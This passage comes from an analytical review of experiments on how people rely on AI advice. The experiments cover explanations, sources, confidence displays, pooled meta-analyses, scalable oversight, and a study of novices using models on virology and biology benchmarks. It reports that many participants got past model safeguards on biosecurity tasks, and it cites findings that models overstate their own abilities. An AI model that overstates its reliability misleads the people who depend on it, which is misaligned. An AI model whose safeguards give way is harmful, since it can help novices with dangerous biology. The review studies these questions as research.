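That last result is suggestive at best. The scores at the 99% level differ by little more than 0.01, and the beliefs are BERT's predictions rather than the opinions of people who had used these eight models. All eight models are also old, and people may have since learned more about what chatbots can do. But whatever the details of this study, a user who overrates a model on one subject will accept too many of its wrong answers, and one who underrates it on another will reject right answers or never ask.

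Telling people how good the model is can create new misjudgments. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (Collins, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people answered multiple-choice questions on four school and college subjects with optional help from a model. On subjects where they had beaten the model in a short quiz, half of them saw a reminder of the two scores and had to click again to see the model's answer. This group consulted the model less often, with little change in accuracy. But they also consulted it less on biology, where nobody had beaten the model and nobody saw the reminder. They may have concluded from its weakness in mathematics that it was weak in general.

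Physicians also seem to notice improvements less as models get better. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to evaluate models' analyses of nine clinical cases. The models' perceived ability rose with their benchmark scores, but at a diminishing rate. If that holds for the newest models, physicians may treat a new model much as they treated its weaker predecessor and reject correct answers at the same rate.

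### Explanations and sources

A remedy for misplaced trust should raise RAIR, RSR or both. If it raises one and lowers the other, its effect on accuracy depends on how many cases each measure covers. For the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, RAIR covered 171 cases and RSR covered 48, so a remedy that lowered RAIR by 1 point would have had to raise RSR by about 3.6 points to leave accuracy unchanged.

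Most chatbots explain their answers without being asked, and many link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on the effects of both features. In it, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right on four of them. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants did not answer on their own before seeing Theta's answer, so the results measure how often they agreed with it, including when they would have given the same answer anyway.

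The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. The last column assumes that the rates at which people agree with right answers and with wrong answers would each stay the same if the model were right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when model was right | Agreed when model was wrong | Accuracy, model 50% right | Accuracy, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
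| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike. Sources moved agreement in the right direction both times. (People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones to begin with because the researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads.)

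Whether sources or explanations lead to higher accuracy depends on how often the model is right, as the final column shows. With a model that is right 90% of the time, explanations alone would produce higher accuracy than sources alone, because there are many more right answers to accept. The two would produce equal accuracy if the model were right about 75% of the time. Even with both sources and explanations, people would score nearly 16 points below the 90% model.

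Kim and colleagues' result seems more favorable to sources than the dermatology study's, probably because the sources were different. Theta's sources were web pages that the researchers found mostly accurate, so a reader who opened one could discover that the answer was wrong. The dermatologists saw only the extracts from which the model had produced its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they supported the answer only weakly.

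Sources also help less if people don't open them. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants usually answered wrongly too, even if they clicked on a source. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time when they clicked, compared with 24.2% when they didn't.

People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. For example, one of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three explanations contained such a contradiction, and a better model would presumably make fewer, leaving readers with fewer clues that an answer is wrong.

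Experts may get more from an explanation because they can check its steps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without a model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those with no model (5.3 to 19.2). A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

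The list also misled radiologists the most. When its first diagnosis was wrong, they gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was sound. With step-by-step reasoning, they repeated a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases, roughly as often as when they saw a diagnosis with no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning therefore did what a remedy should, raising accuracy without making radiologists defer more to errors.

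But some of the improvement came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first item. The rates for wrong advice are therefore based on only the four to seven cases per format that GPT-4 got wrong. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for these differences in accuracy, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

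*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. If this holds generally, it would explain why explanations help in some studies and backfire in others. A radiologist can check a chain of reasoning against the scan, but a layperson reading a fluent paragraph about a disease often has no quicker way to check it than to research the question from scratch.

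Experts can still trust a model's answer too much because its reasoning is good. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians almost never ranked a model's plan first when they had rejected its reasoning. But they trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones. The physicians ranked plans by how willing they would be to rely on them, which may not match what they would do with a patient.

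### Displays of confidence

A model could instead tell users how sure it is. Ideally, it would express doubt only when wrong, and users would know exactly which answers to reject. Actual models fall well short of this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the language models it tested overestimated their ability to solve tasks, and that newer and more capable models were not consistently better at judging it. They remained overconfident even after repeated failures.

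*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a model's uncertainty to 192 people answering hard medical questions. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had estimated itself. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. A third saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model gave them as it wrote. A comparison group saw only the answers.

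None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words, which should have acted as a warning, made people agree with the model more. The single percentage and the diagram didn't change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram was meant to encourage verification, but people who saw it did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, apparently because they relied on the model's description of its uncertainty instead.

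*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested 400 people before and after they saw advice from GPT-4o. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, half of the advice was wrong. People were right 36.0% of the time at first and 46.1% with advice, still below the 50% they would have got by always copying it. Adding a one-sentence warning to verify the information improved both how often people switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong (RSR).

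Highlighting uncertain words and showing the model's argument without its answer both significantly raised RSR but seemed to lower RAIR. Neither these methods nor the warning significantly changed final accuracy, and on a second task, estimating quantities from pictures, none of the three improved people's judgment overall. The warning's success may also not last, because participants saw it on only a few questions, and someone who reads the same sentence under every answer for months will probably stop noticing it.

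Another option is to withhold advice when the system's prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, when an AI system was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without its advice, 50% with it, and 55% when uncertain advice was withheld. Withholding advice reduced needless treatment to about the level of clinicians working alone, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed it. They may have taken the missing advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

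### Prompts to think first

Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people before they accept a model's answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer first or say why the model might be wrong. Doctors and pilots already use checklists and "time-outs" for the same purpose. The remedies discussed so far instead give people more information about the answer or show them less of it. According to *AI Watchdog*, interruptions reduce over-reliance more consistently than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

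*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the interventions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating. *AI Watchdog* describes a study with 373 participants in which three such interventions all failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the most likely to accept advice unchecked.

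Questions about the substance of an answer may work better than a general instruction to think. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions designed to make users reason about a model's answer helped them spot flawed claims. In the child's-dose example, the software could display the question "Does this extract give a dose for children?" The physician would then know what to look for and could check it in seconds. A physician given only a general warning would be as likely to doubt a right answer as a wrong one, and with a strong model most of the doubted answers would be right.

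## Pooled evidence on when human judgment adds value

In the trials described so far, physicians, students and members of the public mostly scored below the model they were using. In the inventory study, however, people and a language model did better together than either did alone. A single trial can't show which result is more typical, because it covers one kind of task and usually one model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to find out.

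### What 106 experiments show on average

The researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using selection rules they had registered in advance. They included only experiments that reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Many of the experiments in these papers compared several conditions, which gave 370 separate results.

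These experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error or quality. To put the results on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| People with AI, compared with | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
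|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks that involve deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks that involve creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

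So on average there was uplift but no complementarity, though some combinations did beat both people alone and AI alone. About 98% of the variation in the second row reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error.

The uplift figure is probably too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a benefit over people alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone, but that comparison may slightly understate how well the combination performs. Picking the higher of two measured scores favours whichever was raised by chance, so the baseline is a little too high when people and AI perform about equally well.

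Most of the systems predate current language models, since the literature search ended in June 2023. In more than 95% of cases, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Few participants could question the AI the way a chatbot user can, so these results are better evidence about how well people judge AI advice than about how well they get good advice from it.

### Why it matters who is stronger

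The largest difference in the table is between experiments where people were stronger alone and those where the AI was. People gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were. In those experiments, people using it outperformed people alone by 0.74 standard deviations, compared with about 0.46 where people were stronger. They still did worse than the AI alone, but only because it was so far ahead. If the effects are roughly additive, the AI led unaided people by about 1.3 standard deviations, and people using it closed a little under 60% of that gap.

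This pattern is partly arithmetic. Someone with the final say can always fall back on their own answer. If they are stronger than the AI, any net gain from its advice makes the pair better than either alone (complementarity). If the AI is stronger, as when a novice uses a model that scores three times as high, the gain must exceed the whole gap between them.

Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, who ran three tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). In one, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone.

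These scores support the suggestion that people judged the AI's advice better on the task they were better at. Under the assumptions of the reliance formula, and if human and AI errors were also independent, people made the right choice in 86% of the bird cases where only one of the two was right, but in only 60% of the hotel cases. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel cases. The exact shares depend on how much the errors overlapped, but no amount of overlap would make the hotel share higher than the bird share.

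### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most of these experiments gave people little opportunity to find out when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answer after each case. Only 10 studies included conditions with such feedback.

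Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its suggestions. With explanations but no feedback, people using the AI did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate comes from only 24 results. This difference may be why explanations had no effect on average in the original meta-analysis. An explanation can sound equally convincing whether the answer is right or wrong, and a user who never sees the correct answer can't learn which explanations to trust.

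None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments to settle the question. Even if they are right about feedback, it is often late, unclear or missing outside the laboratory. A physician may learn the true diagnosis weeks later or not at all, and a patient who takes a chatbot's advice to rest may recover without learning whether the advice was good.

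### Clinicians using language models

Newer meta-analyses cover language models specifically, but they include far fewer studies. Feuerriegel's *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* covers 15 studies with 498 physicians. Physicians using a language model made more accurate diagnoses than those working without one, with a standardised effect of 0.20 (0.12 to 0.29). This effect is small, about a third of the uplift across all kinds of AI, although effects from such different tasks are only loosely comparable.

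The 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues covers ten peer-reviewed studies of clinicians, but few of them measured the same outcome, so some of its pooled figures are nearly useless. In the two studies that measured diagnostic or interpretation accuracy, clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have greatly reduced accuracy or greatly improved it.

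In two studies that used composite scores for diagnosis or management, the gain was 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1). But Wang and colleagues' prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Three pooled studies showed no overall difference in time spent. Documentation quality improved, but rates of factual error remained at about 26% to 36%.

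A second 2026 meta-analysis, by Mingyang Chen, Yijin Wu and colleagues, covers diagnosis and triage. Bokov and colleagues summarise it together with Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone, but the effect varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Bokov and colleagues describe the risks of bias and publication bias as substantial, so the true gains may be smaller.

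The pooled evidence is consistent with the individual trials, in which clinicians rarely beat the model. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an abstract posted by HIFA that covers all kinds of medical AI, reports that clinicians and AI rarely achieved full complementarity across 52 studies. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, but they probably had more room to improve, so this doesn't mean they are better judges of advice.

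### People who beat an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) provides a clear case of complementarity. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so they asked whether non-experts could get reliable answers from a chatbot that often made mistakes.

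Participants answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. One group had questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Chang and colleagues later used in ChatBench. The other had questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, while the chatbot had the full text.

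| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

In the best method, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and based its answer on the attempt that an automatic scorer rated highest. On MMLU, it also saw five worked examples. Even against this tougher baseline, people using the model scored about 10 points higher on both tests.

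The study had only five participants per test, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person did far better alone than the others and also beat the model. This removed the people the model was least likely to help, but it can't explain the result. The average of all five would have fallen to the model's best score only if the dropped participant had got about 26% right on MMLU and 27% on QuALITY with the model's help, roughly the score from guessing among four options.

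Chance doesn't explain the lead well either. With only 100 questions per test, the assisted scores could be off by as much as 8 or 9 points, but the lead was about 10 points on both tests, and all eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the model.

Participants worked hard for these scores. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time so the chatbot's earlier claims could not influence its next answer. On the reading test, they asked the chatbot for a quotation and looked it up in the story. Conversations on MMLU averaged about 11 turns, while the physicians who used GPT-5.4 to write treatment plans averaged only 1.8 exchanges.

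The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which most users never do. This let them learn which tactics worked, and it fits the pattern that Berger and colleagues found. But accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so any learning must have happened early or made little difference.

Bowman and colleagues' finding that users outscored the model alone is now best treated as a historical result. When Chang and colleagues tested people with GPT-4o on mathematics questions from the same exam, users scored significantly below the model alone. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies used different questions and participants, and Bowman and colleagues had a small group who took the task unusually seriously. But GPT-4o was also a much stronger model, and stronger models make fewer mistakes for a user to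 catch.

### What people contribute

We can use these results to test four common explanations of when human judgment adds value. One is that people know things the model doesn't. Real patients surely do, because they can feel their own symptoms, and so do physicians who can examine them. But the physicians' trials hardly tested this explanation, because a written case gives the person and the model the same facts. In the Pakistani trial, physicians did seem to notice some things GPT-4o had missed, but they still scored below it overall.

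However, people can add value without knowing more than the model overall. On MMLU, Bowman and colleagues' participants and the model each scored 57.2% alone, and together they scored 75.4%. The pairing did better because people could spot weaknesses in the model's answers and get better ones by rephrasing their questions.

People can add value by choosing between their own answer and the model's only if they are right in some cases where the model is wrong. In the dermatology study, there were enough of these cases that the physicians would have outperformed the model if they had always chosen correctly between the two answers. They still did worse than the model, so making different errors was not enough.

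It might have been enough if someone else had made the final choice. Berger and colleagues note that human and AI judgments together reliably outperform either alone when they are independent and software combines them statistically. For example, a program might weight each answer by how often its source has been right on similar cases. The physician then still adds value, by giving an independent opinion rather than ruling on the model's. Many trials that found no complementarity may therefore have failed to use what their participants knew.

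A third explanation is that people help when answers are easy to check. On the reading test, a participant could search the story for the quotation in seconds. People had no outside source on MMLU and sometimes accepted plausible false claims. When participants' combined answer was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right 88% of the time on the reading test and 81% on MMLU. This difference fits the explanation, but it could easily be chance because each group had fewer than 90 answers. The experiments cited in *AI Watchdog* provide stronger support, since explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

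The evidence is weakest for the idea that people add value in open-ended work. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the gain from combining people and AI was significantly larger for creative tasks than for decisions, but the average gain on creative tasks, 0.19, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture or a text while the AI fills in the routine parts. This is plausible, but only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks. They also point out that studies of generative AI often omit the score of the AI working alone, which makes complementarity impossible to detect.

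Open-ended work doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Physicians who wrote treatment plans with GPT-5.4 scored below leading models alone, even though they could add to and revise the plans. In the earlier management trial, physicians with GPT-4 roughly matched GPT-4 alone. Human judgment seems to help when a task divides into parts and people do some of those parts better than the AI. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

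### Whether the advantage survives better models

The best predictor of complementarity in the pooled data is that people outperform the AI on their own, which becomes less common with each new generation of models. People may keep an advantage for longer on tasks where models are still weak. For example, participants with models appeared to beat the best model alone on Humanity's Last Exam, where that model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly.

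In 2022, people contributed partly by questioning the model skillfully, and software can take over that work. Bowman and colleagues noticed that their participants' tactics were often simple and systematic, and suggested that developers could automate them. Asking a model to test each answer option separately takes patience but no special knowledge. Once a developer has built that step into the model, a user who does it by hand adds nothing to the model-alone score.

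The advantage people get from private information should last longer. However good a model becomes, it can't take a patient's swollen calf into account unless someone describes or shows it. But the patient then adds value by supplying a fact, and may do best to leave the diagnosis to the model. A better model could even make such facts more valuable, because it would be more likely to interpret them correctly.

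Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a person may also be worth including to prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the combination is less accurate on average. Many of the experiments they pooled could not test this, because they scored only overall accuracy.

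## Novices with models on digital biology tasks

Much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is that novices might use a model in place of training they lack. Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks, in a study that the American company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio released in February 2026. They collected control, assisted and model-alone scores, and expert scores for four of the sets. All the tasks were done on computers, and success on them may not carry over to the laboratory, where Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no significant benefit from models on its full set of core tasks.

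### Participants, tests and models

Ten people answered the written questions over about two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. They alternated between working with and without models, so the written tests compare the same people on different questions. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long coding tasks. Each typically did one task, either with models or without.

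All 57 participants counted as novices in biology, but they weren't typical members of the public. Some had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts, according to Scale AI's account of the study. People with that experience may get more out of a model than first-time users would.

| Test | What it covers | Questions or tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Working out what went wrong in virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
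| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical problems in work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Basic laboratory techniques and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures and papers | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Very hard questions from many fields | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research problems with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
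| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) | Programming for biology, including control of a simulated laboratory robot | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people took the first six tests and the programmers took the last two. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists VCT and LAB-Bench among the three most common public benchmarks in developers' assessments of biological risk.

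When participants worked with models, they could choose among several that were leading in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compare the models' answers. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. Once an hour, participants working with models could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. The control group had ordinary web search. Every 30 minutes, everyone recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

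### Scores on each test

Participants with models outscored the control group on seven of the eight sets. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, corresponding to the rise from about 5% correct to over 17%. Both percentages are statistically adjusted for variability in the data. The 17% is lower than every assisted score in the table below, so it isn't comparable with a model's raw score.

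One score in the table, 43.8% for o3 alone on VCT, comes from a different paper, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. That score is for the full test of 322 questions, while the novices answered a selection of 60. Dashes mark scores missing from the study's text.

| Test | Control | Assisted | Model-alone | Experts | Assistance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, full test) | 22.2% | about 16 |
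| HPCT | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 31.0% | −0.2 |
| MBCT | – | 25.3% | 49.2% (average or best not stated) | 32.5% | 23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% (average or best not stated) | – | 18.3 |
| HLE | – | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) | – | −17.1 or −6.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – | – |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – | – |

On VCT, novices scored about 23 points higher with the models but still about 16 points below o3, closing a little under 60% of the gap between their unaided scores and o3's. That share is within the wide range for physicians in the diagnosis and management trials.

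The comparison with models depends on whether it uses the average model's score or the best model's. On HLE, the best model scored twice as high as the average. A participant who picked a model at random and copied its answer would get roughly the average score. Participants could get the best model's score by always copying that model, but only if they knew which it was. The researchers identified it by marking the answers with a key that participants didn't have.

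On HPCT, the novices tied with the average model. The best model must have scored above that average unless all the models did equally well, so there was probably an assistance gap on HPCT too, relative to the best model. The model-alone scores for MBCT and LAB-Bench appear, from the surrounding text, to be the best model's. If so, the gap to the average model would be smaller than the table shows.

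### What all-or-nothing marking does to the gap

Each question in VCT, HPCT and MBCT lists several statements, and the test-taker has to pick out all the true ones. Questions given to models had 4 to 10 statements. An answer that includes a false statement or omits a true one counts as wrong.

This kind of marking turns small differences in knowledge into large differences in score. Suppose every question had six statements, and people judged each one independently. A control group that was right about 61% of the statements would get 5% of the questions fully right, novices at 81% would get 28%, and a model at 87% would get about 43%. These are close to the real VCT scores. In this simplified picture, the novices are 16 points behind o3 on whole questions but only 6 points behind on single statements.

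The rule also makes it risky to edit a model's answer. If a model correctly marks statements A, C and D as true, but the user doubts D and removes it, the whole question is now wrong. If the model has made two mistakes and the user corrects only one, the answer improves but the score is still zero. A person who makes as many good edits as bad ones can therefore easily lose points, especially with a model whose answers are often completely right.

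Zhang and colleagues also counted how many additions or removals separated each answer from the correct one. By this more forgiving measure, novices with models still did better than the control group at every checkpoint, so strict marking does not fully explain the uplift. Zhang and colleagues do not report this measure for the models alone, so it is unclear how much of the assistance gap would remain under it.

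### Whether the people and the models had the same chances

On the written tests, most differences in conditions favoured the novices, who had more time and resources than models answering a single prompt. The novices still scored 24 points lower than the models on MBCT, which makes the gap more convincing. If they had scored higher, it would have been unclear whether the cause was human judgment or the extra time and resources.

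MBCT is also non-public, as are HPCT and World Class Biology, according to SecureBio's *2025 in Review*. Participants were therefore unlikely to find the questions online, and models were unlikely to have learned the answers in training. HLE and LAB-Bench are public, and a few participants found questions from both benchmarks online. The researchers asked them not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply. They ended HLE early but let LAB-Bench finish because participants could find only a small number of its questions. Leaked questions could also have raised the models' scores if they were in the training data.

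Each score rests on a small number of answers. The study lists two participants per question for LAB-Bench, which means 28 assisted answers if one of the two had models, or 56 if each condition had two participants. The 95% margin of error would be about 18 points with 28 answers and 13 with 56, compared with a gap of 18 points. For MBCT it would be between 10 and 14 points, compared with a gap of 24. The true margins are wider because the same ten people supplied all the answers, so one or two careless participants could have lowered several scores at once.

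The result on HLE is much weaker. With one participant per question, 27.8% is 5 right answers out of 18, and the best model's 21.1% is equivalent to just under 4. A 95% interval for 5 out of 18 runs from about 12% to 51%. This result is poor evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that people add particular value on less structured, open-ended tasks, though the suggestion may be true. Participants had up to four hours per question, and some of the test's questions were online. On the study's longest design task, people with models did no better than people without them.

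### The long virology task

Long-Form Virology was the only set on which models gave no uplift. The control group scored 58.2% and the assisted group 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance with 15 participants. Zhang and colleagues think models had much less to contribute because participants were given the key paper and didn't have to search for it. The assisted group did significantly better on the fourth part, the control group did better on the second, third and fifth, and the two were level on the first.

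Participants with models outscored the average model here, but the comparison is almost meaningless as a measure of what people added, because refusals lowered the models' average. The researchers ran four models ten times each on every part. Two of the four refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal counted as zero. If two models had always refused and the other two had each scored 70%, for example, the average would have been 35%. A participant who met a refusal could switch to another model.

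The models worked without the key paper, but they had web access and consistently found suitable papers by themselves, according to the study's appendix. The missing paper probably lowered their scores much less than the refusals did. In the sixth part, the instructions for people mistakenly left out a section worth 3 of the 10 marks, so the researchers scored people out of 7 and models out of 10. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups of people, who had the same instructions.

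### Novices compared with experts

With models, the novices outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They led by 10 points on HPCT and 5.5 on VCT, while the experts stayed 7 points ahead on MBCT. Differences this size could be due to chance, given the number of answers. On VCT, the margin of error for the novices' score alone is at least 8 points.

The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take up to 90. The experts could use the web and other resources, but not language models or help from colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that novices with a model and more time can do about as well on these questions as experts without a model. It doesn't show how the experts would have scored with one. Testing that would be the obvious way to find out whether knowledge of the field helps people catch a model's errors.

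The largest gain in the study was on a coding task called Fragment, where the assisted group scored 77.8% and the control group 16.7%. Only 15 people did the task, and the scores are consistent with 7 successes among 9 people with models and 1 among 6 without. An effect that large is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain. People with models also did better on the robot task, and both groups scored zero on a third coding task.

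### Why the novices fell short of the models

Zhang and colleagues measured the shortfall but not its cause. In their summary, they attribute it to users not eliciting the models' strongest contributions. Later they suggest under-reliance, citing other research in which people rejected advice from models that outperformed them. Better prompts would help with elicitation but not with under-reliance.

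The researchers may already have the data to tell the two apart, because their software logged participants' queries. But the study doesn't report how often participants submitted a different answer after a model had given them a completely correct one.

The information it does report comes mainly from notes participants wrote after each task. The researchers used language models to label the notes for 21 kinds of behaviour and attitude, such as checking an answer or expressing frustration. Some of the published examples suggest poor elicitation. One participant complained that the model looked for the best answers when the task was to find all the possible ones. On a test that requires selecting every true statement, someone who asks "Which answer is right?" can lose the point even if the model could have judged all the statements correctly. Another participant wrote that models lacked internet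 access, although Gemini Deep Research was available to search the web.

About 80% of assisted participants asked a model for a direct answer at some point, for instance by pasting in the question. The rest apparently never did, or didn't mention it. Choice of model may also have mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages and various other models handled the rest, so many answers must have come from models that were not the best on the test in question.

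Participants also had to judge whether the models were right. The study reports that 83.1% of assisted participants tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe. One person working on VCT noted that Claude accepted an option that Gemini rejected with reasons, and did further research to settle it. Checking like this should raise a knowledgeable person's score above that of either model, but a novice often can't tell which source is right. A participant in the control condition described the available resources as "far too complex for me to understand", and people with models had to check answers against the same kind of material.

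A participant counted toward the 83.1% if their notes mentioned checking something at least once, so the figure doesn't measure how often they checked or whether it helped. The percentage also doesn't fit a count of the 57 participants, or of the smaller number who had models. It does fit 64 out of 77, so the researchers probably counted each person once for every test they worked on.

### Deference

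The study's discussion states that participants who deferred more to the models scored higher, but it gives no correlation or statistical test to support this. The claim is plausible, since novices who always copied a model as good as the one in the table would have nearly doubled their MBCT score.

Even a clear correlation between deference and better scores wouldn't prove that deference caused them. In a hypothetical example, the models all agree on the easy questions, and participants copy the answer and get 60% right. The models disagree on the hard questions, so participants investigate for an hour and get 20% right. Deference would correlate with higher scores even if investigating had raised the score on every hard question. To test whether deference helps, researchers could randomly assign some participants to submit the model's answer unchanged and others to use their own judgment.

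Zhang and colleagues describe the participants as highly deferential in one place and as not deferring completely in another. Both can be true, since a person may copy most answers and edit a few. Under all-or-nothing marking, even a few edits may produce a sizeable gap.

### How reliable the labels are

Based on the labelled notes, the researchers also suggested that models helped people more by correcting errors than by explaining concepts. But participants most often chose explanations (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% chose error detection.

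The evidence for the researchers' view is weak. Their statistical model estimates that access to language models raised the share of answers with a major correction by 37 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 67. Yet only 17% of assisted participants had any such correction labeled in their notes, against 10% of the control group. It is hard to see how the share of answers could have risen that much when so few participants made any major correction. The estimates for frustration and gratitude, at 39 and 45 points, have the same problem.

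Similar caution applies to the finding that 89.6% of participants had no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The labels recorded difficulty for the other 10.4%, and the researchers counted everyone else as having had none, though some may have run into a refusal and not thought it worth writing down. Scale AI describes nearly 90% as "indicating no meaningful barriers", as if they had said so. The high scores are better evidence that safeguards didn't stop people from getting useful help.

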